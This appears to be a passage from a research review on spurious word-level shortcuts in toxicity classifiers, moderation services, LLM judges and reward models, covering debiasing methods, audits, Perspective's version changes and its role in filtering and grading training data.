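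### Correcting the labels instead

These results led Zhou and colleagues to recommend better labels over automatic debiasing. They tried relabelling on tweets in African American English, which raters and classifiers often treat as more toxic than other English:

1. They had the language model GPT-3 rewrite each tweet in the English more typical of white Americans.
2. If raters had labelled the original toxic but a classifier found the rewritten version harmless, they changed the label to harmless. This affected 954 of 8,260 toxic tweets.
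3. They trained a new model on the corrected data.

The false positive rate on tweets in African American English fell from 16.8% to 12.7%, compared with 16.1% for an ensemble built for dialect and 13.7% for training on hard tweets. F1 fell by less than a point. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changed labels and agreed with 84% on average.

The experiment supports relabelling for dialect but doesn't show that it would work for negative words. A tweet should keep its label when only the dialect changes, but replacing a word can change the tweet's meaning. The researchers warn against using GPT-3 in this way outside an experiment.

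### Choosing which words the classifier may see

A later method did better on identity terms using the same tweets. In *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization*, Chuang, Gao and colleagues (2021) trained one network to select words from each tweet and two others to predict the label from those words. One predictor was also given the kind of listed word the tweet contained. If this improved its predictions, the selected words related to the label differently in different kinds of tweet, and training penalised the selection.

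This lowered the false positive rate for neutral identity terms from 8.4% to 3.4%. For swear words, the rate fell only from 63.4% to 61.1%, or to 57.9% in a version that used dialect instead of the word list. Overall F1 fell only from 91.7 to 91.0, but F1 on tweets with neutral identity terms fell from 90.1 to 85.5, which implies the model missed about twice as many of the toxic tweets in that group.

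Deleting every listed word raised the false positive rate for tweets with neutral identity terms to 18.3% and barely changed the rate for swearing. Chuang and colleagues suspect that other words carried the same bias, since no list can include them all.

### Penalising reliance on listed words

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, left the words in place but penalised their influence. They first estimated a word's importance φ(w) by hiding the word and measuring how much the hate score changed, averaged over different surrounding words. Then they trained the model to reduce

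L = L′ + α Σ φ(w)²

where L′ is the usual classification penalty, the sum covers the listed words in the text, and α sets the strength of the extra penalty. The list had 25 group names and related terms, including "muslim" and "black".

The researchers trained BERT on 24,353 posts from Gab and tested it on 1,586 others. To measure false alarms, they also tested it on 12,500 New York Times texts that contained the listed words, and treated every text as harmless. The figures are percentages averaged over ten training runs.

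| Training | Precision on Gab | Recall on Gab | F1 on Gab | New York Times texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 69.9 | 66.8 | 67.9 | 22.2 |
| Listed words deleted | 67.6 | 60.1 | 63.4 | 10.2 |
| Penalty, α = 0.1 | 70.2 | 69.0 | 69.5 | 16.8 |
| Penalty, α = 1 | 64.3 | 69.4 | 66.7 | 9.9 |

Deleting the words reduced false alarms on news by about as much as applying the stronger penalty did. Deletion also lowered recall on Gab by almost seven points. The penalty didn't lower recall there, but it did lower precision, so a larger share of the flagged Gab posts were harmless.

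The penalty also pushed group names such as "muslim" and "mexican" out of the 20 most important words and brought in "blamed", "punished", "poisoned", "infection" and "rotting". Kennedy and colleagues see this as progress, because such words often occur in dehumanising attacks. But people also use them to describe illness or mistreatment, so weakening the shortcut for identity terms could strengthen one for negative words. The model did flag fewer of the news texts, which surely contain many negative words too, and that is some reassurance. However, all of those texts also mention a listed group, so the test can't isolate the effect of negative words.

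### Regularising attention without a list

Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, wanted a remedy that doesn't require anyone to name the problem words in advance. BERT builds its representation of each word from a weighted mixture of the words in the text. If a_ij is the weight that word i gives to word j, the entropy

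H_i = −Σ a_ij log a_ij

is low when a few words receive nearly all the weight and high when the weight is spread widely. The method rewards high entropy during training, so that a word such as "girl" has less chance of deciding the label by itself.

The researchers tested it on template sentences, half of them hateful, after training on three datasets. The table shows the average AUC, in percent, for separating hateful from harmless sentences that mention the same identity term.

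| Training data | Plain BERT | With attention regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Misogyny, English | 71.0 | 80.1 |
| Misogyny, Italian | 47.3 | 48.6 |
| Hate speech, English | 69.4 | 74.3 |

The method helped in English but left the Italian model no better than chance. A better AUC doesn't guarantee fewer false alarms, because AUC doesn't depend on the decision threshold. On the templates for English hate speech, the regularised model's F1 scores were close to those from labelling every sentence hateful, probably because 88% of its training tweets were hateful.

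Kennedy's penalty scored 78.1 on the English misogyny templates, but only 68.6 when its word list lacked "woman" and "women". A method that doesn't use a list avoids the risk of leaving out relevant words.

Attanasio and colleagues also used entropy to find the words plain BERT relied on most. The English ones include "stupid", "shut" and "girls", along with swear words and slurs, but no words for fear or grief. But they also give two examples of tweets about suffering that plain BERT wrongly flagged and their model did not. In one, a woman says she is a victim of rape and abuse. In the other, someone angry at people from school says "im depressed too", among several swear words. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often the remedy helps such writers.

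### Training on counterfactual pairs

People can also write new training examples by making a small change that turns a hateful post into a harmless one, or the reverse. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, compared models trained only on original posts with models for which such edits made up part of the training data. They tested both on posts with identity terms or gendered words, and on HateCheck. These are the results for BERT:

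| Test | Harmless texts flagged, originals only | Harmless texts flagged, with edits | Harmful texts missed, originals only | Harmful texts missed, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, posts | 36% | 43% | 44% | 24% |
| Sexism, posts | 16% | 37% | 64% | 33% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24% | 8% | 35% | 13% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 32% | 49% | 57% | 41% |

The edited examples helped the models find more abuse in all four tests, but false alarms rose in three of them. Edits that changed identity terms were especially likely to cause false alarms. Such edits teach the model to use the group name to tell hateful text from harmless text, an association that a remedy should weaken. Mixing different kinds of edits reduced the problem.

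HateCheck's hate speech test is the exception. Its harmless sentences are small edits of hateful ones, so a model trained on similar edits has an advantage. Sen and colleagues suggest, more specifically, that the model may have learned to recognise sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims" as harmless because 55% of the hate speech edits changed emotional words.

Those edits could strengthen a valence shortcut. Changing "I hate Muslims" to "I adore Muslims" changes both the valence and the label, so a model trained on the pair learns to use valence to predict hate. Weakening the shortcut would require pairs in which valence and label don't change together, like the "sad" and "sweet" sentences about women in the valence grid.

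### Improving the worst group

Recent work mostly tries to raise accuracy on the group of comments where a model does worst. The usual benchmark divides Civil Comments into 16 groups, according to which of eight identities a comment mentions and whether it is toxic. One model examined in *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) had its lowest accuracy, 44.0%, on harmless comments mentioning Black people.

One common method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), gives more weight in training to whichever group currently has the largest errors. Another retrains only the network's last layer, using equal numbers of comments from each group. Ravuru and Srivastava used the second method with the patterns their program had found, so people didn't need to label identities. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%.

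That is close to the best published result. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports worst-group accuracy of 58.6% for plain training and 72.9% for the best method it compares. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) notes that most methods have difficulty exceeding the low 70s. Even the best models therefore misclassify more than a quarter of the comments in their worst group.

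Balancing the training data can work very well if researchers control the data completely. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) tested simple classifiers that read a language model's internal representations. When toxicity was correlated with mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people in the training data, the classifiers that seemed best ranked harmless comments about these groups as more toxic than toxic comments that mentioned neither. Training on data without that correlation removed most of the effect.

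With ordinary training data, reducing false alarms usually means missing more abuse. In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) gave comments from rare groups more weight. The chance that the classifier scored a harmless comment mentioning white people as less toxic than a toxic comment mentioning no group rose from 0.78 to 0.88. But the chance that it scored a toxic comment mentioning white people as more toxic than a harmless comment mentioning no group fell from 0.95 to 0.83. The same trade-off appeared for Christians, women and men, the other groups with enough toxic comments to measure.

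Surana also found that a remedy can lower the average score of harmless comments but increase false alarms at a high threshold. For harmless comments mentioning white people, the average fell from 0.21 to 0.13, while the share scoring above 0.9 rose from 0.5% to 10.4%. A site that removes only comments scoring above 0.9 would have removed more of these comments after the remedy.

Wrong labels are another difficulty, because a method that concentrates on large errors also concentrates on mislabelled examples. *Optimal Transport Reweighting* reports that randomly reversing 30% of the training labels in a set of bird photographs cut group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 90.6% to 52.2%. With the paper's own method, which gives more weight to examples resembling a small reference set, worst-group accuracy fell only to 85.3%.

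*Soft-Label Integration for Robust Toxicity Classification* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) combined group DRO with soft labels. Three people and three language models labelled each text, and a second network learned how much weight to give each label. It adjusted these weights to reduce worst-group errors on 1,000 texts with reliable labels. On chatbot responses, the method reached 89.8% average and 77.8% worst-group accuracy, compared with 79.2% and 59.6% for majority labels.

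Unlike a simple average of raters, this method can correct errors that most raters share, if the reliable labels don't contain them too. However, Cheng and colleagues defined their groups by topic and label, so the result doesn't show whether the classifier relied less on negative words. Their idea of toxicity is also broader than Jigsaw's and includes polite responses that give dangerous advice.

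### Why negative words are harder

Kennedy and colleagues needed only 25 terms, and Zhou and colleagues found neutral identity terms with 26 search patterns. There are thousands of negative words, and their meaning depends more on context. Balancing the data for each one would take many comments. In the invented training set, 60 toxic and 90 harmless comments contain "miserable". Reducing the toxic share of these comments to 10% would take 450 more harmless ones. A thousand such words could require up to 450,000 added comments, but fewer if some comments contain several of the words.

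A list of negative words would also include many that help a classifier detect toxicity. Naming a group seldom makes a comment toxic, so reducing the influence of "Muslim" to near zero is reasonable. Doing the same to "disgusting" would help the classifier avoid flagging complaints about soup but cause it to miss the insult in "You are disgusting". Nearly all abuse of identity groups is negative in tone, so removing negativity as a cue would lower recall, as weakening the swear word cue did for Zhou and colleagues.

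A classifier's reliance on emotion words such as "grieving" or "horrified" may be easier to train away than its reliance on "disgusting". Few words for a person's own reaction are abusive, so penalizing the classifier for relying on them should reduce recall less. The penalty would still make threats that use words such as "afraid" harder to detect.

Websites that use Perspective can't retrain it, but they can adjust its scores. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) describes an add-on that lowers the score when it finds a negated swear word. The add-on cut the score by over 30% for more than 250 of 418 test comments. This kind of rule works because "not" is easy to find, but a sentence like "I am miserable" has no comparable marker to show that the writer isn't attacking anyone.

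### Remedies and negative sentiment

None of these experiments measured how a remedy changed false alarms on harmless negative comments without swear words or identity terms. Wang and Culotta came closest by removing spurious words from a simple classifier, but they did not report separate results for emotion words. Ravuru and Srivastava balanced one set of training comments using ten insult words, but measured the effect on identity groups.

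Some suitable training material exists in Chinese. *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (2025) pairs toxic sentences with harmless rewrites that keep the original sentiment, so an angry sentence stays angry but is no longer abusive. To check whether new rewrites were still toxic, the researchers trained a classifier on about 4,100 harmless and 4,000 toxic sentences from this collection and an older one. A classifier can't separate such pairs by their overall sentiment, so training on them might also weaken a valence shortcut.

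## Do newer models, and models trained on toxicity scores, inherit the shortcut?

Perspective closes at the end of 2026, so websites that use it need another moderation service or a language model that can judge comments. In tests, these alternatives have made many of the same errors with swear words, slurs and names of social groups. Developers have also used Perspective's scores to choose training text for language models and to grade the results, so those models could have inherited its errors. The evidence for this is weaker, because some newer models make errors like those of a toxicity classifier, but the similarity doesn't show where the errors came from.

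### Five commercial services

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited Perspective and four competing services with more than five million queries between March and August 2024. The texts came from four collections. The abuse in Civil Comments and HateXplain is mostly explicit, while the abuse in the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) and ToxiGen is mostly implicit. A language model wrote many of the ToxiGen texts. Half the texts in each test were harmless, and the table shows the percentage of these that each service flagged.

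| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5 | 44.2 | 12.9 | 7.2 |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4 | 76.8 | 50.3 | 39.1 |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4 | 61.2 | 32.0 | 16.4 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1 | 41.1 | 9.0 | 5.6 |
| Perspective | 3.3 | 42.3 | 21.8 | 1.2 |

Perspective has an advantage on Civil Comments because Jigsaw, which built Perspective, collected the labels. On ToxiGen, it missed 75% of the hateful texts, so its rate of 1.2% is less impressive than it looks.

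If 80 of a forum's 1,000 comments were toxic, Amazon's service, at its Civil Comments error rates, would correctly flag 74 of them and wrongly flag 69 non-toxic comments. The audit used only Civil Comments on which all raters agreed, so the services probably make more errors on ordinary comments.

To find the words behind the errors, the researchers applied SHAP to misjudged texts from HateXplain and ToxiGen. SHAP hides different combinations of words and measures how much the score changes, on average, when a given word is visible. The next table lists the words that contributed most to false alarms, excluding slurs and word fragments.

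| Service | HateXplain | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | coward, porn, penis, rats | dumb, asshole, homosexuality, Caucasian, rites |
| Google | tax, Christians, gay, slut, raped | weapon, Mormon, drunk, Hindu, bullying |
| Microsoft | bitch, gay, loser, violence, Arabic | dumb, crap, child, breast, holy |
| OpenAI | traitor, Jews | gay, kill, Chinese, Muslim, Christians |
| Perspective | gay, fucked, loser, coward, balls | terrorist, queer, black, are |

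Identity terms, profanity and evaluative words such as "coward", "loser" and "dumb" appear throughout the table. "Raped", "bullying" and "violence" refer to events, like the words that triggered Perspective in the television news experiment. None of the words names a feeling, but this is weak evidence about emotion words because the table lists only the top five words for each service, and posts collected for hate speech research seldom discuss grief.

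Some of these false alarms are wrong only as judgments of hate speech, since a post that calls someone a loser may well be toxic.

Pleasant words caused the opposite error, with "lucky", "brave", "health" and "protect" among the words that contributed most to missed hate speech in ToxiGen. Both kinds of error would be expected if a classifier used the valence of words as a shortcut for toxicity.

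Two of the researchers then read 928 false alarms and 1,086 misses and assigned a likely reason to each. Depending on the service, 6% to 27% of the false alarms were neutral sentences that name a group, 6% to 9% were replies that object to hate, and only 2% to 6% were harmless profanity. Harmless profanity explained far more of Perspective's errors in the survey by Kumar and colleagues, who looked at the general toxicity score on ordinary social media comments. The audit sampled posts about social groups, where a group's name is more likely than a swear word to cause an error.

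### A filter that reacts to slurs

The live-streaming site Twitch offers its streamers a filter called AutoMod. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) sent AutoMod more than 107,000 comments in private channels, with its discrimination and slur filters at their strictest setting. It blocked 22% of the hateful comments and 16% of the harmless ones.

The researchers took 110 offensive but slur-free comments that AutoMod had let through and replaced the names of groups with slurs. AutoMod then blocked all of them. The comments were already offensive, so the slurs triggered the blocks.

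In another test, GPT-4o took 20 sensitive phrases that were not slurs and wrote educational or empowering sentences with them. Twitch's rules allow empowering uses of such language when the intent is clear, but AutoMod still blocked 89.5% of the sentences at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the strictest one. Because the test used only 20 phrases, a different selection could change these rates considerably.

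Swear words may also trigger AutoMod. On a dataset designed to fool hate speech classifiers, nearly 73% of the harmless comments AutoMod blocked contained profanity. This figure alone doesn't show that profanity caused the blocks, because many of the harmless comments it let through may have contained profanity too.

### Language models as judges

A developer can also ask a general language model whether a comment is toxic. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, tested this approach on comments that human raters considered harmless. They used GPT-4o-mini to separate comments containing an insult, slur or swear word from the rest. Then they asked GPT-4o for a yes-or-no answer and, separately, a toxicity rating from 1 to 5. IsHate, in the table, is a collection of posts labelled for hate speech.

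| Harmless comments | Flagged, yes or no | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments, with an offensive word | 49% | 17% |
| Civil Comments, without one | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| SBIC, with an offensive word | 36% | 18% |
| SBIC, without one | 7.2% | 2.4% |
| IsHate, with an offensive word | 73% | 57% |
| IsHate, without one | 7.9% | 3.0% |

Asking GPT-4o for a rating instead of a yes or no, and flagging only the comments with the highest ratings, prevented most false alarms on Civil Comments. But the remaining errors were more concentrated on comments with offensive words. GPT-4o flagged these about 9 times as often as other comments when it answered yes or no, and about 19 times as often when it gave ratings.

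These comparisons don't isolate the effect of a word, and some comments with insults such as "stupid" may be rude despite their harmless label.

But offensive words can't explain all the errors. On Civil Comments, 70% of GPT-4o's false alarms in the yes-or-no test came from comments without an offensive word, because such comments are about 20 times as common as comments with one. An older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, flagged "Yes you are."

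Wang and colleagues suspected that the models associate certain topics with toxicity, so they put a short introduction before each of 5,000 harmless comments. With an introduction about "something" that "someone" said, GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 0.98% of the comments. When the introduction attributed the comment to a Republican in a discussion about politics, it flagged 2.14%. The same change raised the rate from 0.60% to 0.76% for GPT-4 Turbo, and from 5.56% to 6.62% for a small Llama model. A similar counterfactual test for emotion words, rather than topic and speaker, could compare an introduction about a funeral with one about a wedding.

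Wang and colleagues compared eleven models on Civil Comments, and every one flagged harmless comments more often if they contained an offensive word. Larger models made fewer errors than smaller ones from the same group. All eleven date from 2024 or earlier, so current models probably make fewer errors. The four models that Wang and Song tested in September 2026 did very well on HateCheck.

Models also differ in how they treat a slur in a friendly sentence. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven systems for detecting hate speech. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, where they work, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated slurs as harmful even in sentences that praised the group. The other systems seemed to judge the sentence by its overall sentiment.

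A system that relies on sentiment avoids wrongly flagging friendly sentences that contain slurs, but it could also flag harmless negative sentences, such as "Muslims are grieving". Testing on friendly sentences with slurs can't detect that second error.

These tests show that newer systems can overreact to swear words, slurs and certain topics. None of them has a separate category for expressions of distress, so they don't show how those systems treat a comment about fear or grief.

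### One tool that filters, labels and grades

Of the 241 papers in the 2026 review by Hartmann and colleagues, 18 are critiques of Perspective. The researchers sorted the other 223 by how they used it:

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| As a classifier to compare with others | 83 |
| To measure toxicity in online discussions | 50 |
| To filter training data for language models | 29 |
| To evaluate language models | 61 |

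The last two uses can be combined. A developer scores a large collection of text with Perspective, deletes whatever it flags, and trains a language model on the rest. Later, the developer uses Perspective to score the model's output. If Perspective wrongly rates certain harmless texts as toxic, the model has fewer of them to learn from and is rated as more toxic whenever it produces similar text. The developer can't detect this error from the scores because the scores contain the same error.

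Suppose a developer uses Perspective to filter training data, and it wrongly flags 20% of harmless texts about bereavement but 2% of other harmless texts (both figures are invented). The language model would then be trained on fewer examples of how people write about grief. If the developer also used Perspective to compare two models, one that talks openly with bereaved users and one that changes the subject, it would probably rate the first as more toxic, even if both were harmless.

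Training labels can also make evaluation circular. Researchers have used Perspective's scores to label datasets, trained classifiers and text generators on those labels, and then used Perspective to judge how well they worked. On such a test, a classifier scores higher if it copies Perspective's errors than if it avoids them.

Hartmann and colleagues report that Google and DeepMind have both used Perspective to filter training data, and cite 2021 work by Welbl and colleagues as an example. They also cite a 2021 study by Xu and colleagues on the harm this can do. Perspective too often flags African American English, reclaimed slurs and writing about LGBTQ people, so filtering removes a larger share of this text than of other text. The resulting language models are worse at understanding these communities and at writing in their language.

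This is the best evidence that a classifier's errors can affect a model built with its help, but it concerns dialect and identity. We can't assume it extends to negative emotion words, for which the classifier's error rate is unknown. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their account of the feedback loop rests on qualitative evidence and a literature search. They did not measure how much an error grows as it passes through the loop.

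Detoxify is more directly connected to Perspective, because Unitary trained it on data that Jigsaw had labelled. It learned from the same kind of labels as Perspective, including any errors that raters made about swearing, and this is a plausible reason why both classifiers overrate profanity. Detoxify did not learn from Perspective's scores, so any shortcut it inherited came from the labels.

Some researchers have begun to replace Perspective as a grader. *TriEval* (2026) uses a language model instead, partly because Perspective can change between versions. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026), which tests a way of making language models less toxic, still counts an output as toxic if Perspective scores it above 0.5.

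The "unbiased" version of Detoxify also gives higher toxicity scores to text with negative adjectives. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) used it to score hateful texts that language models had refused to rewrite in harmless words. The refused texts mostly had higher scores than the average text in the same dataset. They may have been more abusive, or they may just have contained more words that raise Detoxify's score.

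### When the grader changes

Jigsaw retrained Perspective several times without announcing every change. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of about 100,000 sentences from the web. The dataset splits each sentence into a prompt for a language model to continue and the original continuation.

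In the published scores, which date from 2020 or earlier, Perspective rated 21,744 prompts above 0.5. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same prompts in February 2023, 11,676 were above 0.5, a fall of 46% (the paper's text gives 49%). The average score of the prompts fell from 0.29 to 0.19.

Jigsaw's new version ranked some texts differently from the old one. About 10,000 prompts dropped below the threshold, but 232 rose above it, which couldn't have happened if every score had fallen. These totals don't show whether the new version relied less on particular words.

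The change also affected comparisons between language models. HELM, a public benchmark, had used Perspective to grade 37 models at different times. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs, 13 models had a different share of toxic outputs, and 24 changed rank. One OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd place (1st is the least toxic) because its share of toxic outputs fell from 10.7% to 9.0%.

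Old scores can also make a new method look better than it is. Researchers often copy the published results of earlier methods and score only their own model's output. If Perspective has become more lenient since then, the new model appears less toxic even if its language is no better. Pozzobon and colleagues therefore recommend rescoring all the texts in a comparison at the same time, but this won't be possible with Perspective after it closes.

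### Do reward models penalise negative words?

A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, and the language model learns to give answers that score highly. Developers usually train the reward model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the answer that people preferred. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, the model's probability that people prefer A is

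P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Training adjusts a reward model's scores so that the preferred answers get high probabilities. If people tend to reject rude answers, and those answers contain many negative words, the model could learn to penalise the words themselves. A chatbot trained with it might then avoid saying anything sad or critical.

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten publicly available reward models. Each model scored every word and word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies ranged from about 128,000 to 256,000 entries.

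One model gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope". Its lowest scores went to words such as "rape", "murderers" and "Hitler", along with slurs and "blacks". The low-scoring words resemble those that trigger toxicity classifiers, but most of the low scores are correct, because words like "murderers" are bad answers to that question. Another model from the same developer gave many of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code, and also to "homosexuals".

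Christian and colleagues also had the reward models score one-word answers to a second question, which asked for the worst thing ever. The models scored negative words higher than positive ones, so they had not learned to penalise negative sentiment regardless of the question. This is good evidence against a simple valence shortcut, although one-word answers are very unlike a chatbot's usual replies.

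The researchers also searched for high-scoring answers of two or three tokens (words or word fragments) with one of the models. The best answers they found for the worst thing were built around "regret" and "despair", with scores of 4.6 and 3.4. For the greatest thing, the best were built around "life" and "love", with scores of 9.4 and 9.0. Longer answers about the worst thing also scored well if they declined to choose and called the matter subjective. Christian and colleagues suggest that the model may avoid negative sentiment even where it would be appropriate.

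The difference in scores only weakly supports that suggestion. Reward models learn from comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 points to the score of every answer to one prompt would leave r(A) − r(B), and therefore the probabilities, unchanged. So a score of 4.6 for one question and 9.4 for another needn't mean that the first answer is worse by the model's criteria. The preference for evasive answers is more informative because it appears among answers to the same question.

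The evidence of a shortcut is stronger for identity terms. Christian and colleagues compared the reward models' rankings of more than 7,000 people, things and concepts with rankings from a website where visitors choose between pairs. The visitors ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the models ranked the term 6,591st on average. The visitors were not a representative sample, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

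### Inheritance or resemblance?

Christian and colleagues note that hate speech classifiers make similar errors with identity terms. They suggest that group names appear too often in the unsafe answers that people reject, just as "gay" appeared too often in toxic Wikipedia comments. If so, the reward models learned the association from their own training data and need not have inherited it from a toxicity classifier.

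Reward models may also be biased against African American English. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on pairs of texts, one in African American English and the other in English more typical of white Americans. All 17 gave higher average scores to the original texts than to versions a program had translated into African American English. On pairs written by people, only 6 favoured the English more typical of white Americans. The models may therefore have been penalising awkward translations as well as dialect. Toxicity classifiers have a similar bias, but the experiment doesn't show that the two are connected.

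Reward models can also learn shortcuts unrelated to toxicity. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) cites findings that many of them favour long answers, lists and emojis. People chose the longer answer in only 56% to 63% of the pairs in public datasets, yet reward models trained on such data developed a strong preference for length. A similarly small preference for cheerful answers in the data could in principle become a strong one in the model.

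Reward models get some of their biases from the language models they are built on. Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on the same language model ranked words more alike, even after controlling for their scores on a standard benchmark. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), a follow-up with controlled training experiments, draws the same conclusion.

Some developers used Perspective to filter the huge collections of text that language models learn from during pretraining. A toxicity classifier could therefore influence a reward model indirectly, through the text it removed. To detect that influence, researchers would have to compare reward models built from filtered and unfiltered text, which neither Christian and colleagues nor Mire and colleagues did.
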